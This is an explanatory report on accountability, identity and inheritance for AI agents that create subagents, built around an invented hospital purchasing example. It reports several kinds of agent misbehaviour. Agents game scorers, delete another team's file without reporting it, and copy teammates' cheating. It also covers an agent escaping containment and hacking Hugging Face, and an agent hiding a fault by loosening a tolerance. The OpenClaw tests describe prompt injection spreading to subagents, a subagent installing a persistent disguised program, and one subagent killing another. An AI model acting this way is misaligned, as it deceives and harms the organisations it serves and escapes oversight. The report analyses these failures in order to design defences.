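# Accountability for AI agents that create subagents and cross trust boundaries

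## How AI agents differ from ordinary software

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools and observes the result. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. Some agents create other agents to help them, and some deal with agents that other organisations run. When an agent causes harm, somebody has to find out what happened, decide who is accountable and put it right. People have long done this for ordinary software, but their methods depend on assumptions about how programs behave, four of which are false for agents.

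### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent from a single prompt to a language model by the loop in which the agent runs. In this loop, the model plans, and the software around it, called the harness, turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back as new input. Reid and colleagues say the model "plans" only in the sense that it produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it.

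Suppose a hospital wants never to run out of examination gloves. A conventional reordering program follows only the rules a programmer wrote for it. It checks the stock count every night, and if the count falls below 200 boxes, it orders 500 boxes of one catalogue number from one supplier. If the supplier has none, the program reports an error and a buyer handles the order by phone.

In an invented example, a purchasing agent gets the same job. Asha, a buyer at the hospital, tells it to restock gloves by Friday for at most $5,000. The usual supplier cannot deliver in time. The reordering program would stop there, but the agent observes the failure and plans again. It creates three subagents (agents that another agent creates and gives part of a task). One searches for prices, one negotiates and one places the order. The negotiator deals with an agent run by a supplier. The hospital spends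 $4,800, within the limit, on unsuitable gloves from a supplier it never approved.

This example is somewhat ahead of what most organisations were doing in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that few of them deliberately connected agents to one another. Coding was the exception, since coding agents already create worker agents for parts of a task. Agents that dealt with customers mostly had narrow jobs and strict limits. But the market was changing quickly, and by November *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) described agents that coordinate with each other as pervasive in research, finance and engineering.

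### What it means to hold someone to account

A widely used definition of accountability comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which set out to establish whether European Union institutions answered to anyone, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

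Bovens meant his definition to exclude some things that are often called accountability. Transparency alone is not enough, because a hospital could publish every message its agents exchange without any particular forum having to examine them or anyone having to answer for them. Bovens also held that the actor must face possible consequences, because otherwise it is only supplying information. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen, who often have no formal power to punish, can still obtain redress. Control is broader than accountability and includes directing conduct in advance, as Asha's $5,000 limit does. Accountability in Bovens's sense begins afterwards, when someone has to explain the $4,800.

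In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and accountability runs back along the same chain. Everyone in the middle both answers to someone and holds others to account, as a minister does with parliament and civil servants. The hospital works in much the same way down to Asha, who answers to the head of purchasing. Below her, delegation continues through the purchasing agent to the ordering subagent, but the definition no longer fits well. An agent can generate an explanation on request, but it is much harder to say what the hospital could do to the agent that would count as a consequence.

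### Four assumptions that agents break

Tracing a harm through ordinary software can take weeks, but investigators can usually assume that a programmer wrote the steps in advance, the program has a stable identity, it uses the authority of a known user, and it works at a pace people can follow.

Ordinary software follows steps written in advance. If the reordering program buys the wrong gloves, an investigator can read the code and find the line with the wrong catalogue number. The code of Asha's agent has no line that specifies the supplier. Its harness contains a general routine that asks the model what to do next and then does it, and the agent chose the supplier while it was running. Reid and colleagues use the term "specification-execution gap" for the difference between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it at runtime. They also note that small changes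 in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, so a second run of the same task may not reproduce the first.

Testers have measured how often agents improvise by breaking rules. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the launch, says that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In the tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The article reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an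 agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

These figures describe behaviour in 25 set situations, so they do not give the probability that a particular agent will misbehave in a particular hospital. The confidence intervals are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. Counts of cheating also depend on the detector. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to count cases, and the institute treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some.

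An agent that doesn't cheat can still act unpredictably. Asha's agent could buy the wrong gloves without breaking any rule, because it filled a gap in her instruction badly. User complaints suggest that this kind of failure may be more common than cheating. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An automated classifier labelled 43.4% of them "overeagerness" and only 6.0% "reward hacking", the technical term for gaming a test or score. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't include a count of the runs that went well, so they can't show how often agents misbehave.

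Cheating rates for single agents may also be a poor guide to teams. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% went on to cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The tasks had automated checks that agents could game, and it is unclear how far the effect would carry over to purchasing. Still, a low cheating rate for the model behind Asha's agent is weak evidence that three subagents reading one another's work won't cheat.

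Ordinary software has a stable identity. A program has a name, a version number and an owner, and it is still there to inspect after it fails. An agent combines a model, a harness, tools and memory, and a change to any of them can change its behaviour. The same specification can also run as many instances at once. Reid and colleagues count each instance as a distinct agent because each has its own context, meaning the text the model is working from. By the time Asha complains about the gloves, the negotiator may have finished its task and ceased to exist. The hospital could start another from the same specification, but the new instance would not have the messages that led the old one to the supplier.

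**Ordinary software acts on a known user's authority.** The reordering program logs in with the purchasing department's account, so its orders are the department's orders. In Asha's case, authority passes from her to the purchasing agent and then to the ordering subagent, and what she authorized can change on the way. "Gloves by Friday for at most $5,000" may reach the subagent as "order these for $4,800". Reid and colleagues observe that agents tend to assume that someone further up has approved whatever request they receive. An outsider may even cause an order to be placed in the hospital's name, because an agent can mistake text in a supplier's message for an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection.

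An AI agent can make new choices faster than people can review them, and approval of one choice does not cover the next. Ordinary programs are also fast, but their speed is tolerable because a person can review a rule once, before the program applies it a million times. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking techniques and had relied on containment that failed, but no person directed the individual steps. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Reviewing them at one minute each would take one person about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

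### Old problems and new ones

The complaint that computers blur responsibility is much older than language models. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022) recounts four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, described in 1996. One was "many hands", where several people contribute to an outcome and it becomes hard to say who caused it. Another was the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable, so that an error no longer looked like anyone's fault. People also used the computer as a scapegoat, as though it were a moral actor. Finally, software companies kept ownership of their products while disclaiming responsibility in the licence terms. A prominent case at the time was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at six sites.

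All four barriers apply to the glove purchase almost unchanged. The model's developer, the maker of the harness, the hospital's IT department, Asha and the supplier all contributed to it. The vendor might describe the mistake as a known limitation of language models and point to its terms of service. The hospital might tell its auditor that the agent did it.

Many of the remedies are also old. Reid and colleagues list several that organisations already use with imperfect human staff: limiting each role to the permissions it needs, having different people start and approve each transaction, keeping records, and vetting suppliers. A hospital that let a junior buyer choose any supplier and approve the payment could have ended up with the same gloves without using AI.

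Three of the four broken assumptions have precedents in ordinary software. Online services change overnight, shared accounts make it unclear who gave a command, and automated trading moves faster than its supervisors can follow. Agents make these problems worse. Only the improvised steps seem different in kind. A conventional bug is a mismatch between what the programmer meant and what the code does, and it can be traced to a line that needs repair. In the glove purchase, every component may have worked as its maker intended. Reid and colleagues make a related point about groups of agents, where some failures arise from the interaction between agents and have no single point of failure.

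Instances of one AI agent share the same flaws, so fifty of them may all make the same mistake on the same morning, whereas fifty human buyers would have different habits. The usual deterrents, such as dismissal, also do not work on an agent that exists for a few minutes.

The lack of deterrents affects how a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. Bovens described four strategies: holding the whole organisation to account, the official at the top, any member the forum chooses, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He considered the last the most morally adequate because it matches blame to contribution. It works only if each contributor can answer for their actions and bear consequences. The negotiator agent that found the supplier does not meet this condition, unlike the programmers and managers Nissenbaum had in mind.

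### Consequences outside the decision

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues that institutions that give a person authority rely on the prospect of consequences as well as good character. The person knows that misuse may lead to an investigation and the loss of a job, professional standing or future access, and this knowledge influences the decision. Bovens noticed the same effect in politicians, who adjust their policies because they expect to have to defend them. An AI agent has no career to protect. After a failure, engineers can alter the model, restrict its tools or shut it down, and a court may order the company to pay. These consequences fall on the people around the system or change the system later, but none is part of the process that selects the action. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

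One of the paper's examples is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen an error tolerance so that the run finishes, which would hide a fault that the scientists need to know about. A scientist who did this on purpose would know that they might be held responsible. An agent does not have to bear the consequences in this way, so it may well predict that the change will conceal a problem and still make it if the deployment rewards finished runs strongly enough.

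One reply DeBardeleben considers is that corporate liability may already be the whole answer, since society holds the manufacturers and users of autopilots and medical devices responsible, not the devices themselves. DeBardeleben largely accepts this and does not want to make the model a legal person, but points out that liability arises only after the harm. To stop a bad action beforehand, the organisation must respond to its exposure to liability by putting controls on the agent. Another reply is that future agents might develop a lasting interest in their own operation or reputation, in which case penalties could deter them. DeBardeleben thinks this is possible in principle but not obviously desirable, because such an agent would also have a reason to resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

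The paper itself proposes that a process should not be the only approver and auditor of an action it suggests. In Asha's case, something other than the purchasing agent would check the supplier against the hospital's approved list before any payment. A second copy of the same model would be a poor choice because it would probably miss the same problems as the first.

The argument is conceptual and does not establish how large the gap is. DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure of accountability on people is often weak and not always fair, and does not estimate how much good conduct it produces. If it produces little, agents lose little by lacking it. The practical advice holds up reasonably well either way, because the hospital needs some check on the purchase before it happens and cannot rely on fear of consequences to provide one.

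### Trust boundaries and governance tiers

The hospital can impose such checks only on systems it controls, and the glove purchase also involves systems it doesn't. A trust boundary is a point beyond which the recipient of a message can no longer assume the sender's identity, authority or good faith. The hospital's negotiator crosses one when it contacts the supplier's agent. It cannot tell from the messages alone whether that agent represents the supplier, is authorised to offer the price it quotes, or describes the gloves honestly. The supplier has the same problem with the hospital's negotiator. Trust boundaries can also exist inside an organisation, for instance between a purchasing agent and a payment system that should not release money merely because an internal agent requested it.

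What an organisation can do about a boundary depends on the rules that hold on both sides of it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers, according to the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents:

- Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent and can set and enforce the rules for the whole system. The purchasing agent and its three subagents fall here. They would still do so if the hospital rented its agent from a vendor, because Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the hospital as jointly deploying one agent.
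- Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, and each governs its own agents. If the hospital and the supplier both traded through a marketplace that verified its members and settled disputes, their agents would meet on these terms.
- In **open environments**, no central body governs the agents. The sensible default is distrust, and each side has to verify what it can and limit the damage from what it cannot.

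The tiers sort cases, and nobody has measured how much riskier each one is. They are mainly useful for showing who is in a position to act. An organisation's deployment decisions determine its tier, regardless of its technical ability, and each tier includes the risks of the earlier ones.

An organisation can also change tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen with systems built to deal with human customers or suppliers. Once the person at the other end starts using an agent, the system includes an agent that the organisation does not govern. The hospital might have approved its negotiator on the assumption that it would exchange emails with sales staff. If the supplier uses an agent instead, and no marketplace rules cover the two agents, the purchase takes place in an open environment. The hospital can inspect, restrict and stop four of the five agents involved,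 but not the fifth, which belongs to the supplier.

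## How agents create subagents and what the subagents inherit

When the purchasing agent created its three subagents, its choices and the default settings of its harness determined what information each one had, which tools it could use and how long it lasted. Asha made none of these decisions and may not have known about them.

### The steps of a spawn

Developers call the creation of a subagent a spawn. They call the agent that creates the subagent the parent, and the new agent the child. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and creates or directs subagents. In the glove purchase, the purchasing agent is the orchestrator and the parent of the three subagents.

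An orchestrator spawns a subagent when its model decides to delegate part of its task. The model can only produce text, so it requests the subagent from the harness, much as it would request a web search. According to OpenAI's October 2026 guide to its Agents API, a service on which other companies build agents, once a developer turns on delegation, the harness gives the model tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents.

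The orchestrator then writes the subagent's instructions. In the coding agent Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in November 2026, the Claude model writes a message summarising the task, and the subagent works from that message. If Asha's agent worked this way, the ordering subagent would receive only the purchasing agent's version of her instruction, and would probably never find out about any condition that version left out.

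Next, the harness starts a new instance of the model with its own context. For an ordinary Claude Code subagent, that context includes the standing instructions for that type of subagent, the task message, the project-wide instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code, but not the parent's conversation so far or the files the parent has read. The harness also gives the child its tools. In OpenAI's API, these include any outside services the developer has connected, along with their credentials (the keys that let an agent log in). The child works on the same files as its parent.

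A subagent runs in its own loop until it finishes, then reports to its parent. A Claude Code subagent keeps its searches and intermediate results in its own context and returns only a summary. The report may also contain a prompt injection from an unreviewed web page. Anthropic therefore labels each report as a subagent's output and adds a notice that any approval claimed in it does not come from the user. The company cautions that these measures don't replace restricting what a subagent can access.

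A subagent can remain available after it finishes its task. Claude Code keeps subagent transcripts for 30 days by default, and Claude can usually resume a finished subagent with its full history. A hospital with a similar product might be able to question the negotiator about the gloves after all, although the saved messages would be better evidence than a newly generated answer. A subagent can also outlast the agent that created it, becoming an orphaned subagent. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, sets no time limit on subagents by default, according to its May 2026 documentation, *Sub-agents*.

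### From a research assistant to swarms of 300

Developers let agents create other agents mainly to work on several things at once and to apply more computation to a task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), an early public account, describes a lead agent that planned a piece of research, created subagents to search in parallel and combined what they found. On the company's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched them one after another and failed.

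The gain was expensive. Single agents used about four times as many tokens (the units of text used for billing) as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. Anthropic also found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on a public test of finding obscure information. The 90.2% gain therefore doesn't show that a group of agents would beat a single agent given the same number of tokens.

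Early versions of the system also delegated badly, creating 50 subagents for simple queries and searching endlessly for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules to the lead agent's prompt about how many agents to use, such as one agent for a simple fact and two to four subagents for a comparison.

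A model may ignore a rule in its prompt, but current products also have limits that the harness enforces. Products differ considerably in these limits and in who decides when to create a subagent. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the June 2026 documentation for its coding agent Codex, Codex created subagents only when a user explicitly asked for them. OpenAI advised users to keep the default of one layer, because deeper nesting could lead each subagent to create several more. By September, OpenAI also let Codex delegate when a project's written instructions called for it. ChatGPT Work, a related product, could delegate without any request at its highest setting.

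Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has gone furthest in leaving the decision to the model. It launched Agent Swarm in January 2026 with a maximum of 100 subagents working in parallel (*Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*) and raised the maximum to 300 in April. The company's help page, *Agent Swarm*, describes an orchestrator that divides the work without predefined roles and directs up to 4,000 steps.

| Product and date of documentation | Who decides to create a subagent | Default limits |
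|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Claude, or the user | 20 at once, three layers deep, no limit on the total |
| Codex, June 2026 | The user | 6 at once, one layer deep |
| Codex, September 2026 | The user, or a project's written instructions | Codex chooses how many at once |
| OpenAI Agents API, October 2026 | The agent, once the developer allows it | 6 at once |
| Kimi K3 Swarm, August 2026 | The orchestrator | 300 at once |
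| OpenClaw, May 2026 | The agent, or the user | 8 at once, 5 per parent, one layer deep |

A limit on how many subagents run at once does not limit the total number a task can create. Over a long session, Claude Code could create hundreds, each with instructions that no person wrote.

Training can teach an agent to delegate. Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator to delegate better and left the subagents unchanged. It rewarded the orchestrator for the quality of the final result, for running work in parallel and for subtasks completed. This combination was meant to stop the orchestrator from handing everything to one subagent or inventing pointless subtasks. An orchestrator trained this way may divide a task partly because dividing tasks earned rewards, so the fact that Asha's agent created three subagents would not show that the purchase needed three. Moonshot AI credits the method with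 "clear accountability", but this seems to mean that engineers know which agent's behaviour to adjust. The method does not oblige anyone to explain the result to a forum.

### Inheriting too little or too much

A subagent with a fresh context may lack information it needs. If the hospital's rule about approved suppliers came up earlier in the purchasing agent's conversation, the negotiator would not receive the rule unless the purchasing agent repeated it. Anthropic advises users that if a subagent must follow a rule that its starting context might omit, they should restate the rule when asking Claude to delegate.

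The alternative is to copy the whole conversation into the subagent. Claude Code calls such a subagent a fork, and by default Claude may start one without being asked. A fork of Asha's purchasing agent would inherit the information about approved suppliers, but it would also carry every rival quote the agent had collected into a negotiation with the supplier's agent.

Users do not always know which of the two they get. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a 2026 discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user compared two overnight runs of Codex. A run with 360 subagents that started from a long, old conversation consumed 2.6 times as much as a run with 352 that started from a new one. Another user examined the source code and concluded that subagents received most of the parent's conversation history by default. These are users' findings about one version of Codex, which OpenAI may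 have changed since, but they suggest that a person could run several hundred subagents without knowing what each had inherited.

A Claude Code subagent normally runs under the permission settings of the main conversation. A developer can define a subagent with stricter settings, but the harness ignores them if the user has put the main conversation into a mode that approves some or all actions automatically. Codex similarly reapplies the choices that the user made during the session, including a choice to run without approvals, even if the subagent's own file sets different defaults. Claude Code does prevent a subagent's definition from switching off permission checks entirely while the main conversation still has them.

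Approvals can also spread between subagents. When a Claude Code subagent asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the harness applies that permission to the whole session. If Asha gave the ordering subagent session-long permission to use the purchasing system, any other agent in the session with access to that tool could use it without asking her.

### A formal model of inheritance

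*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) proposes a model for stating exactly what has gone wrong in such cases. It represents a group of agents as a tree. The main agent, a₀, is the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent has a role, such as retrieval or planning, and a set of capabilities, such as creating subagents, ending them or talking to the user. A subagent may exist for one task or persist. It may be "session-based", holding a continuing conversation with a user or its parent, or "task-oriented", doing one piece of work and reporting back.

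Memory in this model includes everything an agent keeps or retrieves to guide its later actions, including the conversation and any saved notes. A child can inherit all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. A Claude Code fork inherits all of it. An ordinary Claude Code subagent is closer to partial inheritance, because the parent selects what goes into the task message.

Cai and colleagues then state three invariants, conditions that should hold whatever the agents do. Below, a is the parent, b is the child, and X ⊆ Y means that everything in X is also in Y.

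- **Memory:** Let m(a) and m(b) be the two agents' memories. Under full inheritance, m(b) ⊆ m(a). Under partial inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b), where σ(a, b) is the part of m(a) that the parent selected. With no inheritance, b receives nothing from m(a).
- **Resources:** Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), where ρ(b) is the role of b and τ gives the tools and services which that role may use.
- **Termination:** One agent may end another only if it has the capability to end agents and is either the other's parent or the main agent a₀.

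In the glove purchase, the resource condition would keep the price-search subagent out of the purchasing system, and the termination condition would stop the negotiator from shutting down the ordering subagent.

The invariants check a system against a declaration that may itself be poor. A developer who declares full inheritance for every subagent satisfies the memory condition, even though each subagent then receives everything in the parent's memory, including any harmful instruction the parent has picked up. The resource condition restricts which tools a subagent can use but sets no limits on amounts, so an ordering subagent that spent $50,000 with a permitted tool would comply.

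The model is also ambiguous about deeper trees. Its formula lets only a parent or the main agent end a subagent, but the explanation beside it lets a parent end any of its descendants. In a system with three layers of subagents, one in the first layer could end a descendant in the third under the explanation but not under the formula. An organisation that adopted the model would have to choose which rule to follow.

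### Four tests on OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues tested their concerns mainly on OpenClaw, which they chose for its popularity and wide range of features. They ran it in an isolated environment with mostly default settings, enabled command-line access, and messaged the agents through the chat service Discord. They assumed an attacker had already planted an instruction in one agent and examined what could happen next.

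In one test of inherited rules, the researchers gave the main agent a harmless rule to read out a certain file whenever a message contained a particular word. They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the subagent about the rule, but it still read out the file when a message contained the word. In the glove purchase, the equivalent would be a rule that the purchasing agent picked up from one supplier's email and that later influenced the ordering subagent.

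In the formal model, if every spawn copies the parent's whole memory, an instruction planted in the main agent's memory can spread to every child it creates afterwards and to all of those children's descendants. Cai and colleagues call this a worst case. A task-oriented subagent receives the instruction only if it is in the material that the parent passes on at the start.

A default setting determines how common the worst case is. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, subagents start with a clean context unless they are tied to a conversation thread, in which case they start with a copy of the parent's context. The researchers used Discord, the only service that supported such threads. Their result may therefore reflect a mode intended for continuing a conversation, although the version they tested may have had different defaults. The finding still matters to anyone who uses that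 mode, and the joke-telling subagent clearly didn't need the rule.

The test of tools had a more serious outcome. A subagent with an unrelated starting task followed instructions to run a disguised program and set it to start again whenever the user logged in. The harness did not block any step or ask for confirmation. The researchers had enabled command-line access, which they say is not part of OpenClaw's default set-up, but the subagent then received that access regardless of its role.

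In a test of whether agents hold a consistent view of events, the main agent checked that a shared file contained a safe value. A subagent then changed the file, but the main agent recorded it as verified based on its earlier reading. Programmers have long known this problem from other software in which several processes share data.

The paper's formal argument about stale memory covers a case that this test did not reproduce. A child starts with a copy of its parent's memory at time t₀. If someone corrects the parent at a later time t₁, the copy doesn't change. Suppose Asha remembers ten minutes after giving her instruction that the gloves must be latex-free, and tells the purchasing agent. The negotiator is already at work and will keep bargaining for the wrong gloves unless it receives the correction. Similarly, if the hospital finds a planted instruction in the purchasing agent and deletes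 it, any copy in a subagent remains. This follows from the design wherever a child works from a copy that nothing updates, so no experiment is really needed to establish it.

The problem is easier to fix in current products. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish and could not redirect them. Claude Code subagents now accept corrections from their parent while they work, and OpenAI's harness has a tool for sending messages to a running subagent. But the orchestrator still has to recognise that Asha's remark about latex matters to the negotiator and pass it on.

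In the remaining test, the main agent created two subagents that tracked the price of bitcoin. One reported every half hour and the other updated the price every ten seconds. When the researchers told it to, the first subagent found the second and ended it, although neither was the other's parent. An attacker could use the same weakness against a subagent that monitors the others.

Cai and colleagues attribute this termination to the agent's reasoning rather than a distinct tool call. This explanation seems incomplete, because a model's text cannot stop a program until a tool or the harness acts on it. According to OpenClaw's May documentation, each subagent can control only its own children. The subagent in the test may have bypassed this limit, perhaps through the command line, or the tested version may have had looser rules. Anyone designing a defence needs to know how the termination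 happened in order to block the right action.

In the revised November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* documentation, ordinary subagents are isolated and lack the tools for managing sessions and sending messages. Persistent sessions that a user can see and type into are exempt from those restrictions, so an organisation needs to know which kind its agent creates.

### Whether the harness or the model is at fault

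To find out whether the failures came from one company's model, Cai and colleagues repeated the tests with models from five more vendors: MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The same failures occurred with models from all five. The researchers conclude that the harness is at fault and that replacing the model would not provide meaningful security.

The result supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. A harness that gives every subagent command-line access will do so whichever model it runs. Whether a subagent follows a harmful instruction depends partly on the model, and the tests included none of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI now recommend for agents. Newer models might refuse more often. But refusal alone isn't enough protection, because a subagent that usually refuses can still use the command line when it doesn't refuse.

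Two other open-source systems, Hermes and Agent Zero, provide further evidence that a system's design affects its safety. Both create only task-oriented subagents and start them from a limited prompt, so a planted instruction spreads only if the parent includes it in that prompt. Neither supports the combination of subagents that allowed one to terminate another in OpenClaw. Stale memory is still a problem in both, and neither enforces a list of tools for each role, although Hermes asks the user to confirm certain critical commands. Cai and colleagues argue that the two systems are safer largely because they have fewer features, and that adding more could remove this advantage.

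The paper does not give the number of attempts or the share that succeeded, for OpenClaw or for the five further models, so none of these tests provides a failure rate. It also assumes the initial compromise has already happened, so its results are of little use for estimating how likely an attack is to begin. The results are good evidence that the failures can happen in a widely used product, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how often its own agents would fail.

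### A registry, a filter and a log

Cai and colleagues propose three defences and explain how each would have prevented the failures they found, but they report no tests of the defences.

A capability registry would control which tools an agent could use and which agents it could terminate. When an agent created a subagent, it would register the tools and capabilities that the subagent's role required, and nobody could change the entry afterwards. The parent could grant only what it already held. A checkpoint outside the model would compare every action with the registry and refuse any that the subagent's entry did not allow. Permission to terminate an agent would cover only that agent, and only its parent would receive it. For example, if a negotiator tried to order gloves, the checkpoint would refuse, however persuasive the supplier's message had been, because the negotiator's entry would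 not include placing orders.

The paper proves that no subagent can exceed its registered access under this scheme, but the proof assumes that every action passes through the checkpoint. Most of the practical difficulty lies in meeting that assumption. The breadth of each registered tool also matters. Anthropic gives an example of a Claude Code subagent that has no file-editing tools but can still change files through the command line. A registry that listed "command line" as a single tool would permit nearly anything. For the glove purchase, the hospital would do better to register a tool that can only search a supplier's catalogue than one that can run any program.

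Fixing the entry at the start also has a drawback. If the negotiator later needed a currency converter, the purchasing agent would have to create a new subagent with a different entry. That seems acceptable for short tasks, but less so for a subagent meant to run for months.

A memory filter would replace full copying. The harness would divide the parent's memory into segments and label each by sensitivity, for example as public, limited to one task, or privileged. A child would receive only the segments its role was cleared to see. The joke-telling subagent would not have received the rule about the file, because that rule belonged to the main agent's task.

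The filter depends on correct labels, and Cai and colleagues leave how to assign them to future work. Even a correct sensitivity label doesn't show whether a segment is trustworthy. A harmful instruction hidden in a supplier's public price list might be correctly labelled "public" and pass through the filter to every subagent. To stop it, the harness would also have to record where each segment came from and how far to trust that source.

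For stale memory, the paper proposes a revision log, a shared list that the harness can add to but not delete from. If the parent withdrew a piece of information, the log would record the withdrawal and its time. Before using an item inherited at time t₀, a child would check the log and treat the item as invalid if it had been withdrawn after t₀. Asha's correction about latex would then reach the negotiator the next time it consulted the old specification.

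A model might skip the check or misread its result, so the paper suggests a stronger version in which the harness rejects any action based on outdated information. The harness would have to track which information each action was based on. This is fairly easy for a file with a version number and much harder for a conclusion the negotiator reached half an hour earlier after reading the old specification. The log also records changes without checking whether they are legitimate, so an attacker's update would look the same as Asha's. It also cannot undo an order a subagent has already placed.

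### Listing what each subagent receives

The hospital does not have to wait for these defences before it writes down what each subagent should receive. For the invented glove purchase, the list might look like this:

| Subagent | Receives | Does not receive | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price search | The glove specification, the quantity and the delivery date; a tool for reading catalogues | Access to hospital accounts; a way to contact suppliers | It reads pages from unknown sources, so it should be able to do little if one of them misleads it |
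| Negotiator | The specification, the approved suppliers and the highest acceptable price; a tool for messaging those suppliers | Rival quotes; access to ordering or payment | It talks to an agent outside the hospital and could reveal whatever it knows |
| Ordering | Asha's original wording, the specification, the approved suppliers and the chosen offer; permission to place one order | The negotiator's correspondence; a way to contact suppliers | It spends the money, so it needs the means to check the offer and no exposure to the seller's messages |

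Each entry should also give the subagent's lifespan. All three can end once they have reported back, and none needs to run past Friday.

On this list, two of the subagents have the names of the approved suppliers and one has Asha's own words. If the hospital spends $4,800 on unsuitable gloves, the ordering subagent either lacked that information or had it and failed to use it. These faults have different remedies, and an investigator could not tell which one occurred without a record of what the subagent received.

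Such a list describes what the hospital intends, which may differ from what the harness did. In products where subagents inherit their parent's tools by default, a developer has to remove each unneeded tool. OpenAI's API records which agent requested each subagent, but the record can omit the content of the messages between them, so the hospital would have to make sure it also kept the instructions.

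The purchasing agent might also create a fourth subagent that is not on the list. Claude Code lets an organisation restrict the main agent to certain types of subagent, but it ignores any such restriction in a subagent's own definition, so a subagent can create any type unless the developer removes its ability to create subagents. For a purchase as small as Asha's, the hospital could reasonably remove that ability from all three subagents, so that the list is complete before the agent starts.

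## Naming who answers for each agent and giving it an identity

Before the agent starts work, the hospital has to choose a person who will answer for its actions, and give the agent an identity that can be traced to that person. The agent cannot answer for the glove purchase, and even a complete list of what each subagent received would not settle who has to explain it.

### An owner, a purpose and limits

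An agent's owner is the person who answers for what it does. The owner can differ from the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. In the invented glove purchase, the agent acts for the hospital on Asha's instruction. Its owner might be Daniel, the head of purchasing, who decided to use the agent and approved its settings.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that holding agents themselves responsible is impracticable because an AI system has no legal status. It concludes that every agent needs a firm tie to a person or organisation.

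A name alone is not much use. Daniel cannot justify the agent's conduct if nobody ever settled what the agent was for. A research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends tying each agent's identity to a named owner and a business purpose, according to Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*. The hospital's entry for its purchasing agent might look like this:

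| Entry | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Daniel, head of purchasing |
| Deputy | Daniel's second-in-command, who takes over if he is away or leaves |
| Business process | Restocking everyday supplies for the wards |
| Who may instruct it | Asha and two other buyers |
| Limits | $5,000 per order, approved suppliers only, at most three subagents |
| Next review | In six months, or when the owner, model or limits change |

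After the purchase, this record helps establish who has to explain what. Daniel has to explain how an agent limited to approved suppliers could pay a different one, and Asha has to explain why her instruction did not mention the type of glove. Daniel also needs control over the agent, because if only the IT department could change its settings, he would be answering for something he could not correct.

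Nobody can appoint an owner for each subagent, because the purchasing agent may create one and finish with it before anyone notices. A workable rule is to give each subagent the same owner as its parent. The harness then has to record which agent created each subagent, so that an investigator can trace the negotiator back to the purchasing agent and then to Daniel.

### How organisations lose the link to a person

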